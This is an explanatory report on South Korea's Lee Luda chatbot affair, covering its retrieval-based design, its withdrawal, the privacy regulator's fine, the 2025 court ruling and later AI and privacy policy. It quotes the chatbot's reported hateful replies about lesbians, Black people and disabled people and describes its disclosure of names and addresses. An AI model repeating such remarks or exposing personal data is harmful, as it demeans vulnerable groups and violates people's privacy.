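# The Lee Luda chatbot controversy of 2021 and South Korea's AI policy

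## How Lee Luda worked and why it was withdrawn

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021. In those 20 days more than 750,000 people chatted with it. Some of them published its replies disparaging lesbians, disabled people and Black people, and others directed sexual harassment at the persona. Customers of an older Scatter Lab app then found out that the company had built the chatbot from their private messages. The privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab in April 2021, and users sued it.

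Lee Luda happened to launch on the day that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which leads South Korea's AI policy, published its non-binding AI Ethics Standards. Oh (2025), in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, describes the controversy as the start of a nationwide debate on AI ethics. It is harder to establish whether the controversy also changed what the government did. The country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect only in January 2026, and many other things could have led to it in the five years between.

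### Where the messages came from

Kim Jong-yoon founded Scatter Lab in 2011. According to beSUCCESS, a news site on Korean start-ups, he had wanted as a student to know how a girl felt about him, and believed he could tell better from their messages than face to face. The idea became an app called Text At, which SMU (2015), a student project page from Singapore Management University, dates to 2013. Users answered a few background questions, uploaded a thread from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and received graphs and a report on the other person's feelings. A more thorough report cost extra.

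Science of Love followed in 2016 and offered a similar service to couples and hopeful admirers. Users exported a chat log with KakaoTalk's backup function, and the app estimated affection from measures such as reply times, who tended to write first, and the choice of phrases and emoji. People uploaded their most intimate conversations because those were the ones they wanted analysed. Each log also contained messages from a second person, who had not uploaded anything. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that the privacy policy mentioned using the information for "new service development", but that the app gave users no notice of this when they used it.

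Scatter Lab advertised that it had 10 billion messages. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, later put the number used for Lee Luda at about 9.4 billion, from some 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company trained a language model on these messages. It also built a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which the chatbot took its replies. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that, according to the regulator, Scatter Lab had programmed the chatbot "to select and speak" one of the stored sentences.

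### From a stored message to a reply

Engineers call such a system a retrieval-based chatbot. It picks each reply from a "whitelist of candidate responses" (Swanson, Yu and colleagues, *Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots*) rather than composing its own. Yoon's 2023 Hanyang University slides, *이루다 Overview*, describe how Scatter Lab's version chose its replies.

The language model, Dialogue-BERT, was a variant of BERT, a model for analyzing text that Google released in 2018. Scatter Lab trained it to predict hidden words in conversations and detect whether sentences were in the right order. The 2020 version had about 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 400 gigabytes of data. Training on dialogue alone worked best for small talk, which made the KakaoTalk logs so valuable.

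When a user wrote a message such as "My friend told me she's a lesbian. What do you think?", the system took the last ten turns of the conversation, up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Dialogue-BERT turned them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The system then compared this vector with those of the 100 million messages in the response database to produce a short list. It used cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Another model, which Scatter Lab had tuned on examples that people had labelled for how sensible and specific a reply was, scored each candidate against the conversation. The user received the candidate with the best score.

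Suppose a real woman had once messaged her boyfriend about a scene in a film, "Ugh, I really hate it, it's creepy." The line is a fluent answer to "What do you think?" and in the right register, so it might well score highly. A user who had asked about lesbians would read it as Lee Luda's opinion of them. The woman might also have been writing about lesbians, in which case the chatbot would repeat her own prejudice to a stranger. If the user had asked where Lee Luda lived, the best match could have been a message in which somebody gave her boyfriend her address.

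One published reply fits this account closely. Moon (2021), in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, reported that when a user asked whether Lee Luda meant that women's rights were not important, the chatbot replied, "I personally think so". The reply is a stock phrase of agreement that is offensive only as an answer to that question, so a filter that looks for forbidden words in replies would not block it.

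Before launch Scatter Lab did clean the response database. Yoon lists the removal of duplicates, of low-quality messages and of messages that did not suit the persona. A crude remark in a young woman's natural voice could pass on all of those counts, and nobody could have checked the store by hand: a person reading one message a second without a break would need more than three years. Yoon names this as the trade-off in the design. Engineers can delete a bad reply from a retrieval system more easily than they can stop a text-generating model from producing one, but everything depends on the database, and curating it is expensive. (The relaunched version generates its own sentences.)

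Lee Luda drew on sentences that Scatter Lab had stored before the launch and did not immediately learn from its users. By contrast, Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft shut down within 16 hours of its release in 2016, had picked up its abusive language from messages users sent it.

### Twenty days in service

Scatter Lab began a trial of Lee Luda with 1,500 testers on 15 June 2020, according to *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications* (Choi and Hong, 2021). ("Iruda" is another romanisation of the name.) The public launch on 23 December attracted hardly any press coverage. By early January the service had 320,000 users, 85 per cent of them in their teens, and about 210,000 were active each day, Choi reported. Counts of users for the whole period range from 750,000 to 820,000, the figure Kim later gave.

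The trouble started on 30 December, when posts that sexualised the persona appeared on Arcalive, an online forum. Others followed on several boards, with titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave" and screenshots of sexual conversations, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). Kim responded on the company's blog on 8 January. He wrote that he had expected harassment because earlier services had shown him that people would harass an AI of either sex. He said he had blocked certain keywords in advance, but a keyword filter could not stop every improper conversation. He also said the company was considering both male and female chatbots, and the female one had been ready first.

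Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, was not satisfied with this. According to *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021), he wrote on Facebook that women of that age are frequent targets of sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen another age and gender. Months later, Kim replied to such criticism that the developers were themselves women in their twenties and thirties. His reply addresses suspicion about the developers' motives, but not Lee Jae-woong's point about foreseeable abuse, which Kim had said he expected.

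Some users were friendly to the chatbot, some ridiculed it, and some did both. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, collected 639 conversations that users had posted on a Lee Luda fan forum between 1 and 8 January. Three researchers labelled each one for what the user revealed and for whether the post's title matched the tone of the chat. Users expressed positive feelings or opinions in 23 per cent of the conversations and negative ones in 13 per cent. In 16 per cent, the user was friendly in the chat but mocked the chatbot in the title. These shares cannot show how common harassment was, because people choose which screenshots to post and a fan forum does not represent all users.

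The hateful replies became news in the second week of January. Asked about lesbians, the chatbot said it "really hates" them and found them "disgusting", according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* reported that it answered a question about Black people with "They look creepy" and one about subway seats for pregnant women with "disgusting". The English-language reports differ on disability. In Moon's version, a user asks what Lee Luda would do if it were disabled, and it answers "I'd rather die"; in Bu's, the question is "What if someone is disabled?" and the answer is "They have no choice but to die." These are probably two translations of one exchange, since Korean often omits the subject of a sentence. The first expresses dread of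 becoming disabled and the second judges disabled people, so the wording of any single quotation deserves some caution, though the pattern across topics does not depend on it.

Around 10 January, people also began to complain about the data behind the chatbot. Users of Science of Love recognised the source of its material, and some reported that real names, bank account numbers and detailed addresses had appeared in its replies. Moon described a case in which the chatbot was asked for its home address and gave somebody else's. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) treats the case as an example of AI that unexpectedly reveals the personal data behind it. A hashtag campaign demanded an end to the service, and users opened a chat room to prepare a class action.

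Scatter Lab announced the suspension on Monday 11 January and carried it out on the 12th, the day the PIPC began its investigation. Some accounts understate how long the chatbot ran. Chae (2021), for example, writes in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview with Kim, that it vanished two weeks after its debut, but dates the launch to 23 December and the suspension to 12 January, 20 days later. On 15 January the company promised to destroy the chatbot's database and conversation model, but it kept the Science of Love archive from which both had come.

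### The company's explanations

Kim first defended the chatbot on 8 January by saying that it would improve with training, much as a person learns how to behave, and that users would see the first results within three months. Three days later the company apologised and wrote in an email that the chatbot's remarks "do not reflect the company's stance". *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (Chae, 2021) quoted the email. As the headline indicates, the official inquiry concerned personal data, and by 14 January no authority was reported to be examining what the chatbot had told people.

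Kim gave a more useful account of the filter in August. Scatter Lab had run a pilot for about six months with some 2,000 people (somewhat more than Choi and Hong's figure) and had drawn its list of banned words from the biased and violent language in those conversations. The public service then reached roughly 400 times as many people, who found many more ways to draw out an offensive reply. Kim also conceded that the difficulty went beyond vocabulary, telling Chae that "I don't like that person" is harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another. That is a fair explanation of why the filter failed, but the same difficulty existed before the launch.

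Kim's account of the personal data is harder to accept. The company said at the time that it had deleted names, phone numbers, addresses, digits and Latin letters, and that its software had missed some names because of their context. It is plausible that the software missed some names, since many Korean names are also ordinary words ("iruda" is a verb meaning "to achieve"). Deleting digits also leaves the name of a district or an apartment block intact if it is written in Korean script. But the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had made no attempt to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The two statements may concern different sets of data, since Kim spoke of "the database" and the PIPC's finding covered the training data. Kim also told Chae that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics". Even if he was right,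 the company had already admitted in January that some real names had got through.

### The public argument

People immediately disagreed about who was to blame. Lee Jae-woong held the company responsible for offering the public a service that fell short of accepted social standards, and thought it should have filtered out hate in advance. Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, also faulted Scatter Lab for launching without enough simulation and testing, but he wanted schools to teach young people about the misuse of technology as well. Yonhap reported that Namgung Hoon, chief executive of Kakao Games, wrote that the chatbot was not guilty of anything because it merely embodied the prejudices of the young generation. He worried that the government would respond with ill-fitting rules for a young industry. Scatter Lab had selected the 100 million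 messages and could have selected others, which weakens his defense of the chatbot.

Choi and Hong, researchers at the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), traced how the debate changed over time. They gathered 963 articles on the chatbot from the news portal Naver, dated from June 2020 to 9 February 2021, and kept 849 after removing duplicates, very short items and news round-ups. They used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts documents into topics by the words that tend to occur together, and assigned each article to its most likely topic. Only six of the articles predated 8 January. The rest fell into 16 topics over three periods. The table below combines these topics under the broader issues Choi and Hong assigned them to.

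| Period | Articles | Topics | Harassment, hate speech and AI ethics | Personal data | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 January | 340 | 5 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| 13–15 January | 256 | 4 | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| 16 January–9 February | 247 | 7 | 35% | 59% | 6% |

In the first period, the "other" articles covered the suspension, which involved both issues. Afterwards, they covered an online quarrel between men and women. When critics condemned the men who had harassed the persona, petitioners demanded punishment for fan fiction that sexualised male pop idols.

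Within a week, personal data overtook the chatbot's remarks as the main subject. The planned class action was the largest topic of the last period, with 27 per cent of the articles. New privacy rules for AI developers accounted for 17 per cent, and regulation of discrimination by AI for 10 per cent. The method is coarse, because an article about both hate speech and leaked names counts under only one topic, results vary between runs of the model, and the researchers chose the labels. Lawsuits and investigations also produce news for longer than an offensive screenshot does, so the coverage may not reflect what the public minded most.

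Researchers used software that maps the connections between words to analyse news articles and the comments beneath them. They found that people's main concern about data was how Scatter Lab had collected it and what it contained. They attributed this to a better public understanding of AI, which the controversy had encouraged. They based this explanation on their reading of other literature, so it is less secure than the finding about the comments.

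## What the privacy regulator and the court decided

The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating. It found that Scatter Lab had violated the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) in eight ways and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900. South Korea had never before penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. According to Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022), the case was also the country's first to raise the question of whether a company exceeds the purpose for which it collected personal data when it uses them to train an AI system. The PIPC decided that Scatter Lab had done so. A civil court agreed in 2025 and also rejected the company's argument that the training was scientific research.

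### The eight violations

The table follows the list given by Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data without clearly informing users and obtaining their consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data about children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
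| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy or store separately the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collected data about children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Lee Luda | Used KakaoTalk messages for training and operation beyond the purpose of collection |
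| GitHub, a site for sharing code | Published pseudonymised messages with details that could identify people |

None of the eight violations concerns the chatbot's hateful remarks. PIPA governs how companies handle personal data, so Scatter Lab would have owed the same penalty without those remarks. Five of the eight concern the older apps and would have been violations even if the company had never built a chatbot. Text At had been running since 2013, but the PIPC opened its investigation only after the Lee Luda scandal began.

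The company had set no minimum age for any of its services. Yonhap reports that the PIPC counted 48,000 children under 14 on Text At, 120,000 on Science of Love and 39,000 on Lee Luda, for a total of 207,000, although a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. On these figures, about one in twenty of the people who chatted with Lee Luda was under 14. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that PIPA treats information about people's sex lives as sensitive, along with health, political opinions and criminal records, so the rule for it is stricter than the ordinary consent rule. An app that invites couples to upload their private chats will collect a great deal of such information.

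### Why logging in was not consent

Scatter Lab treated anyone who logged in to either app as having agreed to the "new service development" clause in its privacy policy. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, explains why the PIPC rejected this. Users could not tell from the phrase that the company would use their messages to develop and run Lee Luda. The PIPC also did not accept that they had agreed to a service that might reveal their conversations to other people. The clause limited users' control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

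People who uploaded chats to find out whether a partner still loved them might have expected Scatter Lab to use the chats to improve the analysis, or perhaps to start another dating app, but they had no reason to expect that strangers would read their words on Facebook Messenger.

Park, a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, also explains why companies write such clauses. A company that thinks of a new use for its data years later will find it hard to go back and ask every user, so it words the original consent as broadly as it can. But broad wording gives users little idea of how their data will be used, and a regulator may then refuse to recognise their consent. This happened to Scatter Lab, which had collected data for years before it launched Lee Luda.

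Even a better clause would not have covered the other person in each conversation, who had not logged in to anything. Neither Jo nor Park mentions a separate finding about these people. There may have been as many of them as the 600,000 users the PIPC counted.

The PIPC also objected to the response database because Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised the messages in it before the chatbot sent them to users. Messages used only for training may or may not be recoverable from the model, but the chatbot sent messages from the response database to strangers word for word.

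### The messages on GitHub

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had also published AI models on GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and gave the sex of the people talking and whether they were friends or lovers. PIPA allows a company to give pseudonymised information to others, but Article 28-2(2) forbids including anything that could be used to identify a particular person. The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had broken this rule.

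Accounts differ on how precise the place names were. The Future of Privacy Forum describes them as "excluding districts and neighborhoods", while Jo and Park both write that they were at the level of districts and neighbourhoods. Park's Korean text has two bracketed remarks, "surnames not included" after the names and "district and neighbourhood level" after the places. The English version probably applied "not included" to both by mistake. The difference matters because an acquaintance could recognise somebody from a first name, a neighbourhood and the fact of a relationship.

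The sample also had one name for every 65 messages, which gives some idea of how much identifying detail ordinary chat contains. At that rate, the response database of 100 million messages would have contained about 1.5 million names, though Scatter Lab may have cleaned the two sets differently.

### Can training a chatbot be scientific research?

Scatter Lab would not have needed consent if it had qualified for an exemption that the National Assembly added to PIPA in February 2020. The exemption lets companies process pseudonymised information without consent for purposes such as statistics, scientific research and keeping records in the public interest. A company pseudonymises data by deleting some of it, or replacing some or all of it, so that nobody can identify a particular person without additional information. For instance, it might replace each customer's name with a code and keep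 the list matching codes to names elsewhere. The exemption applies only if the data is properly pseudonymised and the purpose is permitted.

The first requirement is difficult to meet with chat messages. A company can delete the column of names from a spreadsheet, but a message can identify someone without containing a name or number. If it mentions "your sister's bakery opposite the station", people who know the family will understand whom it means. Park considers it practically very difficult to find and remove every such detail from free text. He suggests that the authorities should not punish a company that misses some of them without intent or gross negligence, but admits that companies would still not know how thorough they had to be. Such leniency would not have helped Scatter Lab with its training data, because the PIPC found that the company had not tried to clean it at all.

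The company arguably met the second requirement. PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technology development and privately funded research, so a commercial motive does not disqualify a project. Park reads the exemption as letting companies pseudonymise data to develop new services. Training a language model on Korean conversation is technology development by ordinary standards, and Scatter Lab's engineers experimented to find which data and methods worked best.

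But if all technology development counts as research, a software company could describe nearly everything it does that way, and the requirement of a permitted purpose would exclude very little. Even if training Lee Luda's model was research, running the chatbot was a public service that depended on sending users the stored messages themselves. The argument for the company is therefore much stronger for the training data than for the response database.

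The PIPC consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups before it decided. Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said afterwards that "even the experts did not agree" and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. He did not say which point had divided them. Neither Park nor the Future of Privacy Forum reports any ruling on whether commercial training can count as scientific research. The PIPC did not need one to find against Scatter Lab, because the research exemption covers only pseudonymised information and the company had trained its model on messages that still contained names and addresses.

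A month later, on 31 May, the PIPC published a checklist for AI developers with 16 items and 54 points to verify. Several of the items address mistakes Scatter Lab had made. According to Koo, in *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident*, the checklist gives examples of proper consent forms, covers the restrictions on publishing pseudonymised data, and includes an instruction to destroy data that is no longer needed. A company that wants to use pseudonymised data without consent must check whether its purpose is a permitted one, "such as scientific research". Developers of commercial chatbots would have wanted the checklist to settle whether their purpose qualified.

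### The penalty and the promise to delete

The 103.3 million won consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. Together they came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. PIPA caps administrative fines, which usually punish lesser violations, at fixed amounts. It ties the surcharge for more serious violations to the company's revenue, so the surcharge will be small for almost any start-up, however many people the company has affected.

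The PIPC also issued corrective orders. Scatter Lab promised to carry them out and said it would keep children under 14 off its services. In January the company had promised to destroy the database and the model, but neither Jo nor Yonhap reported that the PIPC had ordered or checked this, so the only assurance is the company's own promise. Destroying the model as well as the database mattered because a model keeps what it has learned from messages after its owner deletes them. But Scatter Lab could train another model on the archive it had kept, and it could not recall any copies that people had downloaded from GitHub in the previous 15 months.

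### The users' suit

On 12 June 2025, more than four years after users began to organise in January 2021, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. It found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain "clear, meaningful consent", according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the international law firm Hogan Lovells. The court rejected the company's arguments that the data were sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training was scientific research and so needed no consent.

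The court's ruling on research went further than the PIPC's reported reasoning, but it may be fragile. Scatter Lab needed to win on both pseudonymisation and research to use the exemption, so it lost once the court found the pseudonymisation inadequate. An appeal court could uphold the result on that ground and leave the research question undecided.

The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (US$73 to about US$290), according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells gives neither the number of plaintiffs nor the reason the amounts differed. South Korean courts generally consider how sensitive the information was, how large the breach was and how the company responded. Only the sensitivity would differ much between Scatter Lab users, so plaintiffs whose messages dealt with sex or health may well have received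 more. The awards are well below the maximum of 3 million won that the Act lets people claim without proving any financial loss.

The suit was not a class action in the American sense, although Hogan Lovells and Lee both call it one. Chambers points out that PIPA provides no class action for damages. People have to bring their own claims, and those who stay out of a joint suit receive nothing from it. Paying even the lowest award, 100,000 won, to all 600,000 users would have cost Scatter Lab 60 billion won, about 580 times the PIPC's penalty. The company never faced a sum of that size because most people do not go to court over so small an award.

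Scatter Lab had appealed by the middle of July 2025. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported since.

### How privacy law has changed since

The PIPC can now impose much larger penalties than in 2021, when the surcharge could not exceed 3 per cent of the revenue related to the violation. Since 2023 the limit has been 3 per cent of total revenue, excluding any revenue the company proves is unrelated. On 11 September 2026 the maximum rose to 10 per cent of total revenue for repeat violations, breaches that affect 10 million people or more, and breaches after a company has failed to comply with the PIPC's corrective orders, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that companies that have invested in data protection can have their fines reduced by up to 40 per cent.

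A case like Lee Luda would probably still fall under the 3 per cent limit, since it involved 600,000 users and the company had not been penalised before. The new rules are aimed at the large leaks of recent years. In August 2025 the PIPC imposed a record surcharge of about 134.7 billion won on a telecommunications carrier that had leaked the data of more than 23 million users. That is roughly 5,900 won per user, about 34 times the rate Scatter Lab paid.

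Guidance on chat data took longer. The PIPC published a guideline on pseudonymisation in April 2022, but it covered only structured data, such as tables. The commission extended it to images, speech and other unstructured data in February 2024, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2024). This was almost three years after it penalised Scatter Lab over unstructured data. A further guide, in July 2024, set out when developers may train AI on publicly available personal data. It excludes conversations between private individuals from that category, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 'AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2024).

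Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, '생성형 인공지능(AI) 개발활용을 위한 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2025) summarises the guide most relevant to a company in Scatter Lab's position, the one on generative AI of 6 August 2025. A company that wants to train a model on its own users' data may rely on their original consent or contract if the training falls within the original purpose. Otherwise, it must show that the new use is reasonably related to that purpose, pseudonymise or anonymise the data, or find another legal basis. Under this test, Scatter Lab could probably have used the chats to improve Science of Love's estimates of affection, but it would have had trouble explaining how a chatbot for strangers was related to those estimates.

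#### The SK Telecom ruling

Some people object to pseudonymisation itself because it allows a company to use their data without asking them. On 19 October 2020, two months before Lee Luda's launch, a customer of the mobile operator SK Telecom emailed the company to demand that it stop pseudonymising their data for research, statistics or archiving. The published judgment does not name the company, but *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* (Lee, 2025) does. SK Telecom refused, and five customers sued in February 2021, relying on Article 37 of PIPA, which gives people the right to demand that a company stop "processing" their personal information. The Seoul High Court accepted in December 2023 that this right covered pseudonymisation.

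The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) unanimously overturned that judgment on 18 July and sent the case back. It reasoned that PIPA defines pseudonymisation separately from processing. The court regarded pseudonymisation as a protective measure similar to anonymisation because it lowers the risk of identification, whereas processing can endanger people's privacy. It also considered the purpose of the 2020 amendment, which was to encourage the use of data in new industries, including AI.

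The argument from definitions is not entirely convincing. The Act counts editing as processing, and a company that deletes or replaces parts of a record is editing it in the everyday sense. The court is right that this step itself makes people safer, but it also allows uses that would otherwise require their consent, and the customers wanted to prevent those uses.

The Supreme Court's ruling came five weeks after the judgment against Scatter Lab and does little to help the company's appeal. Under the ruling, users could not have stopped Scatter Lab from pseudonymising their messages, but the district court faulted the company for doing so inadequately. The Supreme Court did not consider what counts as scientific research.

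#### Training on the original data

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that may make pseudonymisation unnecessary for some AI projects. Once it takes effect, six months after promulgation, a company will be able to develop or improve AI using lawfully collected personal information in its original form, for purposes other than the one it was collected for and without new consent, if the PIPC approves each case. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) lists four conditions: the AI must be difficult to develop with pseudonymised or anonymised data, the company must have safeguards in place, the project must serve the public interest, social benefit or the interests of the people concerned or third parties, and the risk to people's interests must be clearly low.

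The PIPC had already permitted some uses of original data under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that temporarily exempts new products from certain rules. In *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the PIPC gives the examples of software that detects phone scams and self-driving robots. Park considered the sandbox as a solution in 2021, but thought it fitted poorly with a law meant to protect people's rights and wanted the legislature to settle the matter. The legislature has now done so by leaving much of it to the regulator. Min (2026) objects to this in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, written shortly before the vote, and asks who will supervise the PIPC when it decides case by case which companies don't need consent.

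Lee Luda would have been a poor candidate for approval. Scatter Lab could have argued that cleaning the messages made them unsuitable for training, and that companionship is a social benefit. But it would have struggled to show that using millions of intimate conversations posed a clearly low risk, and it had not collected all of them lawfully. The amendment also covers only the development of AI, and BKL advises companies to examine separately whether they may provide the data to third parties. Scatter Lab provided data from its response database to third parties with every reply.

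## How the Ministry of Science and ICT responded

The PIPC could fine Scatter Lab for misusing personal data, but it could not act on the chatbot's remarks about lesbians or disabled people. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which was responsible for AI policy, had hardly any power over those remarks either.

Two provisions of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization came closest to letting the ministry make Scatter Lab change or withdraw Lee Luda, but neither gave it that power. Article 56 allowed an assessment of how influential digital services affect society, and Article 21 required companies to follow the minister's technical standards if their technology closely affected people's lives or physical safety. The government's Trustworthy AI Strategy of May 2021 (*사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능을 위한 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)*, 2021) discussed both. In it, the government acknowledged that it had put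 off the Article 21 standards because of the state of the industry. Those standards would probably not have covered a chatbot for small talk anyway, and the government expected the Article 56 assessments to end in recommendations.

### The AI Ethics Standards

The ministry had already published a set of ethical standards on the day the chatbot launched, so the controversy cannot have caused them. It wrote them with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy institute. According to the ministry's announcement, the work began in April 2020 as part of a 2019 national AI strategy. The ministry released a draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December.

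The Standards place "humanity" above all other values and derive three principles from it: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose as a tool for human life. Ten requirements make these principles more concrete: human rights, privacy, diversity, avoidance of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

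Some of the Standards' requirements closely fit Scatter Lab's mistakes. The data management requirement is that developers should use personal information only for its intended purpose and minimize bias in their data. The diversity requirement covers discrimination by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion and nationality. The list is open-ended but does not name sexual orientation. The harassment of the persona is harder to match to a requirement, because the requirement to avoid harm concerns harm to human beings and, according to an appendix, the Standards do not treat an AI system as a person.

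South Korea already had written standards against much of what went wrong, and they were in place for all 20 days that Lee Luda was in service. But the ministry had deliberately made them a moral code for companies to apply to themselves, and it did not want to restrict research or burden businesses unfairly. It set no order of priority among the principles and left the people affected to work out any conflicts through discussion. Companies would get practical help later, through checklists and training.

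### A seminar in February, a strategy in May

Four civic groups demanded a thorough investigation and punishment of Scatter Lab, according to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. The ministry took a gentler approach, announcing on 31 January 2021 that it would hold a seminar on 2 February to seek a "balanced policy direction" and ensure that "AI ethics issues do not hinder the development of AI technology and industry". Kim Jung-won, who headed its information and communications policy office, promised checklists, ethics education and investment in related technology, according to Koo's *Seeking Human-Centered AI*. The ministry had already promised the checklists and education in December 2020, before the complaints about Lee Luda.

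Officials later changed their emphasis. In November, Park Yoon-kyu, who by then ran the same office, told another seminar that trust in AI "must precede the development of the AI industry" (Asia Economy's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*). He cited public concern about privacy invasions and deepfake crimes.

The Trustworthy AI Strategy came out on 13 May, between the two seminars. Lee Luda appears on its first page as an example of the unexpected problems that AI can cause, along with a fake video of Barack Obama and a "psychopath AI" that MIT researchers had built as an experiment. Later in the document, the government attributes the chatbot's withdrawal to possible privacy violations, bias in the data and algorithm, and sexual harassment by users. In *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'*, Cha reports that the minister, Choi Ki-young, said the incident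 had given society "many challenges on how to deal with AI reliability". He promised clearer standards so that companies would not be confused and the public would not be harmed.

The plan had three strategies and ten tasks, with a timetable to 2025.

| Strategy | Task | What the government planned |
|---|---|---|
| Build trustworthy AI | Guides, testing and certification | Guides for developers, tests based on them, and voluntary certificates from industry bodies |
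| | Help for small companies | One online platform for data, computing power and testing |
| | Research | Technology for explainable, fair and robust AI |
| Use AI safely | Training data | Common standards for public and private producers |
| | High-risk AI | A definition, and a duty to tell users about it |
| | Impact assessment | Trials on public services, then private ones |
| | Legal changes | Four items from a roadmap of December 2020 |
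| Raise awareness | Ethics education | Courses for developers, schools and the public |
| | Checklists | One for developers in 2021, others for providers and users in 2022 |
| | Public discussion | A forum of experts and a website for comments |

Under this plan, the government wanted to try voluntary certification first on chatbots and smart speakers, because many people used them and ethical problems were likely. But it also used the chatbot as its example of a low-risk system. In a sample list of five safety checks, a self-driving car needed all five, while a chatbot needed only the exclusion of abnormal data from training. That check would have done little to prevent Lee Luda's offensive replies, since a normal message could become offensive in the wrong conversation.

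The data standards were more relevant. Under them, producers of training data would have to check that they had complied with privacy and copyright law, and that the data was varied and accurate. The government also planned to publish 1,300 datasets by 2025, up from 191 in May 2021. A start-up with a good public source of Korean conversation would have less reason to collect people's private chats.

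The government committed itself only to a duty to notify users of high-risk AI beforehand. It left three other rights for "medium- to long-term" review: to refuse the service, to ask for an explanation and to object to the result. Some reports suggested that users would get more than this; Cha, for example, wrote that they would be able to do all three. Even all four measures would have been of little use in the Lee Luda case, because the chatbot's users knew that they were talking to an AI system, and many of the people whose messages it sent out had never used it.

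For 2022 to 2026, the government set aside 45 billion won (about US$40 million) for research on explainability and 20 billion won for research on fairness. The explainability project would add explanations to models designed without them, and the fairness project would find and correct bias in systems such as hiring software. The government was still planning the research on robustness. Explainability received the larger sum, although it was hardly a problem with Lee Luda, since engineers knew well enough where the chatbot's replies came from.

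Much of the strategy would probably have existed without the chatbot. The checklists, the education and the legal changes all dated from 2020 or earlier, and the European Union had proposed its AI Act three weeks before the strategy was released. The affair's influence is easier to see in details such as the government's case for helping small companies. The government pointed out that Lee Luda's maker was a specialist AI company with 5 billion won from SoftBank and a chief executive on a *Forbes* list, and a weaker company was unlikely to manage its own ethics if this one could not.

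### Scatter Lab writes a checklist

In February 2022 the ministry launched an AI Ethics Policy Forum of 30 experts with KISDI and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body. Scatter Lab became one of its main test cases. At the second meeting, on 8 June, the company presented a draft ethics checklist that it intended to follow voluntarily and described the improvements in a pilot version of Lee Luda 2.0 (Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*). Kim Jong-yoon brought the final draft to the third meeting, on 26 August. A company that makes an AI writing tool presented its own checklist. The ministry planned to publish versions that other companies could use (Cha, in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*).

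The government's strategy included some sample checklist questions. One was whether a company had used personal information to train or develop its system. Scatter Lab could have truthfully answered yes in 2020 and carried on. A more demanding question was whether developers had set up a way to trace the system's development, for example by recording the sources of the training data. Having to list "private messages from a dating app" as a source might have led a company to check whether the senders had agreed.

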